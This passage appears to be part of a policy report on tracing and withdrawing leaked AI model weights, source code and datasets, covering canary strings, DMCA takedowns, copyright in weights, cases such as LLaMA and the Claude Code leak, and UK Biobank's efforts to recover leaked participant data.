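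Canaries can also show that a model was trained on a dataset, and the owner can calculate the false-positive rate exactly. Suppose the owner generates 1,000 random strings, plants one in the dataset and keeps the other 999 secret. The owner then measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each string, which requires the weights or a service that reports probabilities. If the model was not trained on the dataset, each string is equally likely to rank first, so the planted string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. If the owner plants three canaries, each with its own 999 unused strings, the chance that all three rank first is one in a billion.

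Failing to find a canary string in a model is very weak evidence of innocence, because models often fail to memorise a string they saw only once, and ordinary data cleaning tends to remove random-looking text. The canary must also stay secret. Some makers of AI benchmarks publish theirs so that honest developers can filter the benchmark out of their training data, but the string then appears on web pages that discuss it, and a model can learn it there without ever seeing the benchmark.

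Rare real data can serve the same purpose by accident. In 2024 a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of a Chinese model from the MiniCPM series. Zhang and Goldstein recount that part of the evidence came from asking the models for the modern equivalents of ancient characters found on oracle bones, for which very little training data exists. Shared knowledge of this kind shows that two models have a common source, but it can't by itself show whether the copyist took the weights or only the data.

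An owner that planted no markers can use a membership test, which tries to tell whether particular records were in a model's training set. Models tend to find text they trained on slightly easier to predict, so the tester looks for records that the model predicts unusually well. The tester also needs to know how well the model would have predicted those records without training on them, because some text, such as a cliché, is easy for every model to predict. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a proper baseline may require training more models with and without the records, which is prohibitively expensive for a large model. On large language models, tests of single records have often done little better than guessing.

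Testing a whole dataset gives much stronger evidence than testing one record, because weak signals add up. Suppose a test flags 5% of records a model wasn't trained on and 7% of records it was. A result for one record is worthless as evidence. But if the model was trained on a set of 10,000 records, the test would flag about 700 of them. Without that training it would flag about 500, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 45.

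All of this depends on the 5%, which the owner has to estimate from comparable records that the model certainly did not see. If those records are newer or on different subjects, they may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training. A 2-point difference caused this way is indistinguishable from one caused by theft, and adding more records only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The owner can avoid this problem by choosing some records at random before anyone outside receives the dataset and never releasing them. Without this fair baseline, the owner will probably have to argue at trial that its comparison set was fair.

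Even a very strong result would show only that the developer trained on this dataset or on another containing the same records. The developer might have bought the data in good faith or downloaded it from a public leak. The result also would not show that the developer still has the files, since it could have deleted them and kept the model.

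## Takedown notices and what they removed

Owners who find a public copy and are confident they have identified it correctly usually start by asking the website to remove it. The standard tool is a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. A notice costs almost nothing and does not require a judge's approval. The two main sites for sharing models and code, Hugging Face and GitHub, belong to American companies.

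### How a notice works

Websites have a legal reason to comply with takedown notices. A site that hosts an infringing file for a user could owe damages, up to $150,000 for a single claim according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*. Section 512 of the US Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* frees the host from that risk if, among other conditions, it removes the file "expeditiously" once the owner notifies it. The statute sets no deadline in hours or days. Hosts have no duty to look for infringing files themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. If someone uploads the same file again under another name, the owner has to find it and send another notice.

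A valid notice can be a page long. The owner or its agent signs it, identifies the copyrighted work and the infringing material, tells the host where to find that material, and gives contact details. The sender must also declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, declare that the information is accurate, and swear under penalty of perjury to be acting for the owner. The statute applies the penalty of perjury only to that last statement, so an authorised sender who is wrong about the infringement has not committed perjury. GitHub's form is stricter because the sender must also swear that the information is accurate.

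If the owner claims a whole repository, or project folder, GitHub disables it promptly. If the owner claims only some files, GitHub gives the user about one business day to delete them. It cannot disable single files, so if they are still there after that, it disables the whole repository. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but leaves the parties to settle whether the claim is valid. It publishes the notices it receives, with personal details removed, so some of the cases below are well documented.

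The user can answer with a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the host removed the material through a mistake or misidentification. The host passes this to the owner and must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving it, unless the owner first sues for an order against the user. In the counter-notice, the user must give their name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Anyone who posted a leaked model anonymously would therefore have to identify themselves to get it back online, which probably deters more people than any weakness in their legal case.

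Owners can also ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the host to identify the uploader, and the clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order. This may be more useful than the removal itself, because it can identify someone who has a copy and whom the owner can sue. US appeals courts have refused to extend the procedure to internet providers that only carry traffic, so it does not help to identify people who share a torrent.

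Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice owes damages, including legal fees, to the people it injures. Most careless mistakes create no such liability because they aren't made knowingly. The procedure covers only copyright, and GitHub has separate channels for trademarks and sensitive data. But owners are often more worried about confidentiality, as with the participant data that UK Biobank has sent notices to GitHub about.

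### How one notice can disable thousands of repositories

Any GitHub user can fork a public repository with a click, which creates a linked copy in their own account. A popular leak can have thousands of forks. GitHub used to disable all of them whenever it disabled the parent repository, but stopped in 2014. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that forks may differ from the parent in significant ways. Since then, copyright owners have had to check each fork and name it in the notice.

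GitHub relaxes this rule when people are copying a repository faster than the owner can list the copies. If the owner named every fork that existed when it sent the notice, GitHub also disables forks created afterwards. Anthropic (2025) used this exception in March 2025 against the OpenAGI project, whose maker had extracted the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and removed the login requirement. The notice listed the parent repository and 11 forks. GitHub disabled 15 repositories, so three more forks had apparently appeared before it acted on the notice.

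For networks of more than 100 repositories, the copyright owner need not list the forks. It can instead declare that it has reviewed a representative number and believes that all or most of them infringe to the same extent as the parent. GitHub may then disable the entire network, even though nobody has reviewed most of it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that GitHub received 2,661 notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. The number of disabled repositories is therefore a poor guide to how many copies of a leaked file an owner has had removed.

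### Whether anyone holds copyright in weights

Everything so far assumes that the owner has a copyright, which is rarely in doubt for source code written by people but very much in doubt for weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes copyright in weights as unlikely and identifies no US decision that had squarely established one as of mid-2026.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue against copyright protection for model weights. US copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an AI system to a customer instructing a commissioned artist. The prompter is not the author of the result, because the system determines how the instructions are carried out. Model developers are in a similar position. They choose the data and the training method,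 but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation, and weights are useful mainly for what they make a computer do.

The best argument for copyright in weights is an analogy to ordinary software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it and a machine produced it. Someone who copies a file of weights copies it whole, just like someone who pirates a program. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights are not a translation of any human text. This seems right, but it leaves open how much control over training would make a person the author. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post from January 2024, allows for that possibility but treats the functional nature of weights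 as the harder obstacle. Under EU case law, expression that technical function dictates does not count as original, and a weight can only be expressed as a number.

A different theory treats the weights as a compressed copy of the training data, or of a new work derived from it. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that copyright in the data would then extend to the weights. This argument is risky for a developer because other people own most of the texts. A novelist whose book was in the training data might have a better claim to take down a leaked model than the company that trained it. The developer could instead claim copyright in the collection as a whole, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping whatever is available and filtering it automatically is creative enough.

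EU law also provides a separate right in databases, which requires substantial investment but no creativity and lasts 15 years. Wolters Kluwer's post argues that weights could qualify. However, the EU's Court of Justice counts only money spent on collecting existing material, not on creating it, and training looks a lot like creating. The post's answer is that training organises information already in the data, an ingenious but untested argument. Only companies and people based in the EU can hold the right, so the French company Mistral might have it where Meta and Anthropic would not.

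An owner can avoid some of this by citing the other files in the model's folder, such as the documentation and the program that runs the model. People usually wrote those, so copyright covers them. But the uploader can delete them and post the weights alone, since anyone with a compatible program can still run the model.

Doubts about whether weights are copyrightable have mattered less in practice than one would expect, because the host doesn't decide the question and has a good reason to remove the file. While the law is unsettled, an owner who sincerely claims a copyright is not knowingly misrepresenting anything. The question reaches a court only if the uploader files a counter-notice and the owner sues. Before suing over a US work, the owner would generally have to ask the Copyright Office to register a file of numbers as a work of authorship. The owner would also risk a judgment that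 weights are free to copy, which would weaken every later notice. An uploader who is willing to be named and to fight is therefore in a stronger position than the procedure suggests. Trade-secret law suits weights better than copyright does, but publication can destroy the secret.

### Removal under a site's own rules

A site can also remove a model for breaking the site's own rules, whoever owns the copyright. In 2022 Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber who uploaded it had trained himself on millions of posts from a forum full of extremist content. An owner of leaked weights can likewise ask a site to remove them under any rules it has against stolen, private or dangerous material.

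| | DMCA notice | Request under the site's rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner must claim | Copyright in the work | A breach of the rules |
| What the host risks by refusing | Liability for infringement | Often only its reputation |
| Time limit for the host | "Expeditiously" | None, unless the site sets one |
| What the uploader can do | Send a counter-notice, after which the owner must sue or see the file restored | Use whatever appeal the site offers |
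| Later uploads | Each needs a new notice | The host may choose to block them |

A request to remove weights under a host's rules doesn't depend on a doubtful copyright, but the host can refuse it. A cooperative host could block later uploads with the same hash, but this would miss quantised copies, the form in which leaked models often circulate.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta offered the models to researchers it approved individually, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan.

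At two bytes per weight the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the download takes

130 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 10,400 seconds,

or about 2.9 hours. The smallest model takes 19 minutes. If everyone who finished downloading the largest model then passed on one full copy at the same speed, the number of copies would double every 2.9 hours and pass 1,000 in a little over a day. Demand sets the real limit, of course, but a torrent that people want does not stay small for long.

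By 6 March, three days after the torrent appeared, Meta had begun asking for removals. In that time, one home connection could have downloaded the largest model 25 times. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice to a user that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had made public. According to the notice, Meta had called the upload an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Vice attributes the notice to GitHub, but it more likely came from Hugging Face, since it refers to a "published model" and Delangue was the one who made it public. Delangue also warned users not to upload the weights.

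Meta's request to GitHub came two weeks later. *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, named one repository, llama-dl, and included the sentence about a representative number of forks. It identified the copyrighted work as "LLaMA", with a link to Meta's announcement, but did not explain why model weights would be protected by copyright. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

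That figure is weak evidence of how many copies of the weights existed. GitHub does not accept ordinary files above 100 megabytes, and llama-dl was a short script that downloaded the weights from another server. GitHub disabled 403 copies of that script, which made the weights somewhat harder to find for people who had never heard of the torrent.

The repository's owner responded with *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023), dated 31 March, which asserted that the 65-billion-weight model was not copyrightable. Its first reason was that Meta had trained the model on public data. This is one of the weaker arguments, because a new work drawn from public material can have its own copyright. The dispute produced no ruling on weights, but it drew attention to Meta's broader position on copyright. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* picked up a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright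 to protect its model while arguing against copyright law elsewhere.

No notice could remove the torrent, because it has no host. In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) complained to Meta that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". On 18 July, 137 days after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, with a licence that allowed most commercial use. After that, few people had reason to look for the leaked version. The release probably did more to reduce the leaked model's use than all of Meta's notices, but this approach would not help an owner who wanted to keep such a model out of circulation.

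### Miqu and WizardLM 2

Mistral reacted differently when Miqu, its derivative of Llama 2, appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged the leak within days, saying that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had posted a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model. He did not publicly demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider giving credit.

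A Hugging Face user posted a complaint titled *Ethical issue(s)* on the model's page, asking for the model to be removed out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open models. The replies were mostly mocking. One person promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and another said they were putting it on a torrent. They may have been joking, but a formal notice could have prompted people to make more copies. The discussion page was still online in November 2025, so Hugging Face had evidently not deleted the repository by then.

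Mistral's restraint made sense because the model was old, the company had a better one on the way, and its claim to own weights derived from Meta's would have been complicated. But that restraint means the case can't show whether a determined effort to remove the weights would have worked.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft had little legal ground for pursuing them, since it had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable copyright permission. Microsoft knew exactly when the files went up, controlled the page and could delete them without anyone's cooperation,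 but it still acted too late to prevent copying.

### Claude Code

The largest takedown so far concerned source code rather than weights. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code and accidentally included a debugging file of about 60 megabytes, which anyone could use to reconstruct the program's 512,000 lines. Copies were on GitHub within hours. Anthropic sent GitHub a notice naming the repository nirholas/claude-code and claiming that most of its forks infringed too. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the next day that GitHub had disabled more than 8,100 repositories.

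Many of the affected repositories had nothing to do with the leak. Anthropic also runs a public Claude Code repository of documentation and examples that anyone may fork, and people who had forked it began to receive takedown messages. One developer's fork contained no leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed to the public project. The repository named in the takedown notice was presumably in the same fork network as the public one. According to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reproduces a PC Mag report, Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that hitting legitimate forks was unintentional, and Anthropic soon cut the claim to one repository and 96 forks.

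About 99% of the 8,100 repositories fell outside the final claim. Press accounts that credit Anthropic with removing 8,000 copies of its code overstate the number by a factor of about 80. Some reports also incorrectly state that Anthropic sent 8,100 notices, which would be three times as many as GitHub received from everyone in 2025.

The declaration about a representative sample appears to be wrong. If the 96 forks on the final list were the only infringing ones, the chance that three forks picked at random from the network would all infringe is about 1 in 600,000. Whoever reviewed the forks must have looked at an unrepresentative group, perhaps those made directly from the leaked copy. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown illegal, but the statute penalises only knowing misrepresentation, so if Cherny's account is right, the affected developers probably have no claim for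 damages.

Anthropic's copyright was also less secure because Claude reportedly wrote around 90% of the program. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, but O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* points out that this does not settle the question nationally. On the strictest view, a program written entirely by AI might have no copyright. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs* (2026) raised this possibility within days of the leak.

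Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, takes a more moderate view that is probably closer to the law. Engineers who select, arrange and revise what an AI system writes can hold copyright in those contributions. The protection is thinner than for a program written by hand, but someone who copies all 512,000 lines copies the human contributions too. Anthropic therefore has a fairly strong claim against exact copies, but a much weaker one against people who took only parts or rewrote the code.

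Before the notices had taken effect, a developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the code in Python. The result, Claw-Code, collected 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub in a day. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot (2026), the programmer behind one such rewrite wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. PiunikaWeb thought the rewrites looked safe, at least in theory. Freire is less sure, because although anyone may copy a program's ideas and functions, translating it into another language can infringe copyright if the translation carries over protected expression, such as a creative way of organising the code.

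The traditional way to reduce the risk of copyright infringement is a clean-room rewrite, in which one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. Software can do both steps overnight, but Jenkins notes that the separation between them may then exist only in the software's architecture. When Jenkins wrote on 30 April, no court had compared Claw-Code with the original, and Claw-Code was still online. Exact copies of the original were also still available on decentralised sites that do not process takedown notices.

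Rewriting is mainly a problem for owners of code, because converting a file of weights into a different set of numbers that does the same job takes a good deal of further computing. The nearest equivalent for weights is distillation. Fine-tuned and quantised versions usually remain recognisable, although the doubts about copyright also apply to them.

### How fast a removal would have to be

In each of these cases copiers had plenty of time, as a comparison with the speed of an ordinary home connection shows:

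| Files | Size | Download time at 100 Mbit/s | Time before the first known removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 130 GB | 2.9 hours | About 3 days |
| Miqu, 70 billion weights at half a byte each | 35 GB | 47 minutes | None known |
| WizardLM 2, smallest version | 14 GB | 19 minutes | A few hours |
| WizardLM 2, largest version | 282 GB | 6.3 hours | A few hours |
| Claude Code | 60 MB | 5 seconds | About a day |

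Only the largest WizardLM 2 model might have taken longer to download on such a connection than the time available, and people with faster connections copied it anyway. File size gives an owner some protection, since a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take 44 hours to download at this speed. But 4-bit quantisation cuts that to 11 hours, and a server in a data centre may have a connection a hundred times as fast.

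After the first few hours, the owner has to aim to keep the model hard to find. Suppose people upload it *r* times a day, and each upload stays up for *t* days before the owner finds it and the host removes it. On average, *rt* copies are then online at any moment. If the uploads come independently and at random, the chance that none is online is e^(−rt). With 10 uploads a day, each lasting two days, an average of 20 copies are online, and at least one is almost always available. To make the model unavailable half the time, the owner would have to get each copy removed within 1.7 hours.

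When interest fades and uploads fall to one a week, the same two-day delay leaves no copy online about 75% of the time. Notices therefore work best against leaks that few people care about, or long after the initial excitement. This calculation covers only sites that respond to notices, and a single torrent can keep a copy available even when those sites have none.

### Evidence from films and books

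There seem to be no controlled studies of takedowns of model weights. Economists have studied the effects of enforcement for films and books, where they can compare affected people or titles with unaffected ones.

In June 2011, German authorities shut down kino.to, a very popular site for unlicensed films. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) studied the effects using records of which websites individual people visited. Unlicensed viewing fell only briefly, because people moved to other sites. Not many switched to paid services, and the audience ended up spread across more sites than before, which would make the next shutdown harder.

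Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone in Britain in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services. But when internet providers there blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users watched less pirated material, and their use of legal subscription sites rose by 7–12%. This suggests that removing one source accomplishes little while equally convenient ones remain.

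*Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (2016) by Imke Reimers is the closest parallel to a campaign of takedown notices. It covers books whose publisher had hired a company to find and remove links to pirated copies. E-book sales of the protected titles rose by about 14%, and print sales did not change noticeably. This is evidence that removing links deters some people, even when the files still exist somewhere.

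The finding about convenience probably carries over to weights. Someone who wants a chatbot for amusement will not search through torrents when there are good open models to download legally. But people need a streaming site every time they want to watch something, whereas a model works indefinitely after a single download. These studies also measure success as lower average piracy or higher sales. A publisher benefits from each reader who gives up and buys the book, even if most pirates carry on.

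An owner worried about misuse cares much more about the people who are hardest to deter than about casual users. Suppose 10,000 people want to use a leaked model, and 100 of them want it badly, for a cyberattack or to build a competing product. If removal deters 80% of the casual users and 5% of the determined ones, the number of users falls by 79%. That would be a very good result for a publisher, but 95 of the 100 people the owner was worried about would still have the model.

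## Withdrawing a leaked dataset

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million volunteers. This medical research data is very different from the text that language models train on, but UK Biobank has described in unusual detail its efforts to withdraw leaked copies. Unlike makers of public training datasets, it had the advantage of knowing which institutions had permission to hold the data.

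More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, according to Rocher and Morley's editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. Researchers could download the data to their own computers from 2012 to mid-2024. The files contain no names, addresses or health-service numbers. Each volunteer has a code number, which is different in each research project's copy.

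### Health records on GitHub

Between July 2025 and April 2026, UK Biobank sent GitHub 110 takedown notices targeting 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers. After the Guardian reported on the leaks in mid-March, Rocher and Morley put the total at 80 or more.

Most of these leaks seem to have been accidents. Scientific journals increasingly expect researchers to publish the code behind their results, and they often keep that code in the same folder as the data. A notebook, a file format many scientists use for analysis, can also store the tables its code has printed, so publishing the notebook publishes the tables too. According to UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, the charity's automated checks cover spreadsheets, notebooks, genetic and imaging files, code and archives. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published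 online* describes one exposed dataset with millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants.

Copyright gives a host a legal reason to remove leaked medical records even if UK Biobank can't reach the person who posted them, though it seems an odd way to deal with such records. *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, says that UK Biobank sends legal notices only after failing to identify or contact the researcher. UK Biobank may also have wanted to avoid an argument about privacy. It maintains that the files contain no personally identifying information, so it would be awkward to ask a website to remove them as private.

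The copyright claim is not especially strong. US copyright doesn't protect facts, and a diagnosis is a fact, so UK Biobank would have to show that it selected and arranged the data with some creativity. Britain has a separate right in databases, but the US procedure doesn't cover it. As with weights, these doubts have probably mattered little in practice, because few researchers would want to sign a counter-notice defending the publication of data that their institution had promised to keep secure.

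Deleting a file from a code repository doesn't fully remove its data, because Git, the software that tracks changes to the project, keeps earlier versions. UK Biobank's scanner therefore searches each file's full history for patterns such as participant numbers. AI agents then read the suspicious repositories and judge whether the data is real. These searches run daily on GitHub, GitLab, Gitee, Hugging Face and Zenodo, and UK Biobank says it identifies new cases within 24 hours. It also gave researchers until 30 April 2026 to register their public code accounts, which should make it easier to work out whom to contact.

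The scanner can't search private repositories or laptops, and a file without participant numbers is harder to detect. Leaked data can also remain in public archives. In the June 2026 report of its Oversight Committee, UK Biobank (2026) lists Software Heritage among the sites where it pursues exposed data. Software Heritage copies public code from sites such as GitHub so that it survives if the original disappears. A notice to GitHub doesn't affect the archived copy, so the owner has to find that copy and ask the archive separately to remove it.

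A surviving copy can do more harm if someone can work out whose records it contains. The Guardian tested this with a volunteer's help and found the volunteer's record from two easily known facts. UK Biobank's chief executive told participants in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026) that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified" in 14 years. That is consistent with the Guardian's result, since its volunteer had agreed to take part. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none, because someone who recognises a neighbour or a politician in a leaked file has no reason to tell UK Biobank. People also can't change their medical history as they would a leaked password, so an old copy stays sensitive for decades.

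### The April 2026 listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that participant data was for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. UK Biobank was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but its checks had missed all the listings. An independent expert who reviewed the incident for the Oversight Committee thought UK Biobank might not have found out without the tip.

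Over the next three days, staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. The vast majority offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download legally. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants. At least one of those three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, according to *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026).

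Staff traced the data using small samples. They approached one seller as a potential buyer and received screenshots, and the monitoring company obtained an extract from another listing. UK Biobank could tell which project had received the data by comparing the samples with its own records. The project-specific numbers help protect privacy and also work as a watermark.

One listing was traced to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where the project leader said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login. At Tongji Hospital, the project leader gave a similar account of a temporary employee. The screenshot in the remaining listing showed participant numbers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. That hospital contacted the seller and reviewed the dataset on offer, which matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's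 Hospital. UK Biobank still had no clear explanation in June. Perhaps the seller had data from both projects, or had copied the screenshot from somebody else.

The sellers seem to have exploited a gap in UK Biobank's controls. Since August 2024, most researchers have had to access the data through its cloud platform, which blocks downloads of the original files. They could still download their own results, and no software checked whether a results file was really a slightly modified table of participant data.

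On Friday 17 April, UK Biobank wrote to three Chinese institutions and sent details of all the listings to Alibaba's published takedown address. It also hired a Chinese law firm to monitor the pages and send notices about any that remained. On Monday it asked the UK government for help, and by Tuesday morning all the listings it had reported to the minister appeared to be gone. Alibaba's ordinary complaints process had had only one full working day by then, so the listings might have come down without the government's help. When some new ones appeared, Alibaba removed those too, then set up an automatic keyword search to catch others.

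Alibaba took a week from the tip-off to remove the listings, which is quick for a leak that crosses borders, but it removed only the advertisements. Xianyu can't deliver files, so its sellers send them by other means, and some listings mentioned Quark Cloud Drive, an Alibaba storage service. Removing a listing makes the seller harder to find but leaves the file in place. A keyword filter also leaves the file in place, and a seller can get around it by advertising "British health records" without naming the charity.

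The Oversight Committee acknowledged that its account relied heavily on what the institutions had said, with limited opportunity to verify it. The main claims had quite different support as of June:

| Claim | Evidence | Had UK Biobank checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| The three listings involved real participant data | Samples matched UK Biobank's records | Yes |
| The samples came from particular projects | The same comparison | Yes |
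| The reported listings were gone | The pages had disappeared from Xianyu | Yes |
| Unregistered people had exported data through colleagues' accounts | Statements by two project leaders | No, but a review of access logs had begun |
| The seller at Xiangya had deleted the data | A researcher said the seller was under instructions to delete it | No |
| The Tongji employee had no other copies | The hospital said it had inspected the employee's storage devices | No |
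| Nobody had bought the data | Murray said the vendor did not believe there had been any purchases | No |

The evidence from Xiangya is weaker than attested deletion, because an instruction to delete doesn't show that the student obeyed. The project leader did separately confirm deleting the project's own older downloads. The inspection at Tongji is better evidence, because someone other than the seller looked at the devices. But the hospital had an obvious interest in finding nothing, and it couldn't inspect an online account it didn't know about.

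The belief that nobody bought the data is hard to assess. Alibaba can presumably see payments made through Xianyu, but a buyer and seller who met there could have arranged payment elsewhere. The monitoring company also obtained five datasets connected with the listings. Four were public statistics, but the fifth contained real participant records, which an earlier customer could have obtained too. "No confirmed sales" is accurate, but the evidence does not establish that UK Biobank contained the incident rapidly, as it concluded.

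UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April. This prevented further exports but did not affect the copies already outside the platform. It also harmed legitimate users, some of whom reported missed thesis deadlines and lost work. According to Caixin, a Chinese news organisation, Collins said on 22 October that an independent security firm had cleared the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and health data bodies.

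### Copies downloaded before 2024

Researchers who had obtained the data legitimately held many more copies. Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank let more than 4,000 projects download participant data under three-year contracts that required them to delete it at the end. A project could involve several institutions, each with its own contract. In April 2026, about 1,200 of these projects were still running, and the last can keep its data until April 2027.

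According to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), Lord Tarassenko asked in the House of Lords on 28 April for even a "semi-accurate estimate" of how many project leaders from before 2024 had not complied. Five weeks later, UK Biobank reported that it had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data, and that about 700 had failed to confirm deletion even though their contracts had expired. About 200 also had exemptions from the 2024 restriction on downloads.

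Some of the 700 institutions probably deleted their copies years ago but never confirmed it, because they ignored the emails or the recipient had changed jobs. Others may have confirmed deletion but forgotten a backup. Even if each institution had a 99% chance of deleting everything, independently of the others, seven would still have a copy on average, and the chance of full retrieval would be only 0.09%.

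Since June, UK Biobank has tried two ways of improving these odds. One is to make future access conditional on deletion. Collins (2026) announced in *UKB-RAP* that researchers and institutions would regain access to the platform only after completing their training and annual reports and deleting the data from finished projects. This gives a university a reason to pursue its own staff, because one department's missing confirmation can delay another's work. UK Biobank had already suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless with the data.

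A company whose weights have leaked rarely has this kind of leverage, since someone with a working copy of a model may need nothing more from its owner. UK Biobank also has little leverage over the people it most needs to influence, such as a researcher who has left the field or a seller who never had permission. Severe penalties may even discourage people from reporting stray copies. If a report could lead to a whole university losing access, whoever finds a copy has a reason to delete it quietly, or to leave it there and say nothing.

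UK Biobank also hired outsiders to gather evidence of deletion. Its procurement notice, *Data deletion Inspections* (2026), names the accounting firm KPMG and the standards body BSI, which will contact about 1,000 institutions between them. This is more than the 700 in the June report, possibly because the inspections cover ongoing as well as completed projects. UK Biobank skipped competitive tendering, citing extreme urgency. D3 Tenders, a procurement database, values each contract at £1.25 million before tax, or about £2,500 per institution across both contracts.

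That should pay for someone to ask questions, examine deletion records and follow up suspicious answers, but hardly for a search of every server and laptop at a research hospital. The notice describes collecting and reviewing evidence, despite the word "inspections" in its title. This should be better than a simple assurance, because an outsider can challenge vague or inconsistent answers, but for most institutions it will probably fall short of verified deletion as defined earlier. Auditors could thoroughly inspect a random sample of institutions and use the results to estimate how reliable the other answers are. UK Biobank's contracts allow audits, and the Oversight Committee recommended choosing targets by risk, which is better than random sampling for finding offenders but makes it harder to estimate how many there are.

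Collins said most researchers had complied with the deletion requirements by the autumn, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. Some remained barred because they had not removed participant data from private code repositories. This is progress since June, but hundreds of copies could remain, and the audits can't reach people who obtained the data from a public leak. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it is too late for data already leaked online.

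### Datasets that their makers withdrew

UK Biobank at least had a list of institutions to contact. Makers who withdraw a public dataset usually don't know who has it.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), the best-known study of what happens after a dataset is withdrawn, Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers citing three datasets of faces and people. Two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had gone offline in 2019 after criticism that the people in them had never agreed to take part. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC contained surveillance footage of people walking around Duke University's campus. Researchers still used these datasets, or others made from them, in hundreds of papers published after the withdrawals.

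Other sites still offered copies, and many derived datasets had their own names and web pages, so an author could use one without knowing that the original had been withdrawn. The count also understates continued use, because it covers only published papers and companies often don't reveal what they train on.

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to online images, with captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding links to suspected child sexual abuse images in the dataset, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed, and urged people with the old version to switch. Only about one link in 2.6 million was removed, so someone who kept using the old copy would probably not notice a difference.

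A list of links can be easier to withdraw than files because when a website deletes an image, the link stops working in every copy of the list. This doesn't remove images that people have already downloaded, and training a model on them requires downloading them. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on a subset of LAION-5B. The company Runway removed its page for the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset, but other users' copies remained available.

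Books3 contained the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library. The programmer Shawn Presser released it in 2020, and it became part of the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. In August 2023 an archive site called The Eye removed its entire copy of Books3 after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group whose members had published only a small share of the books.

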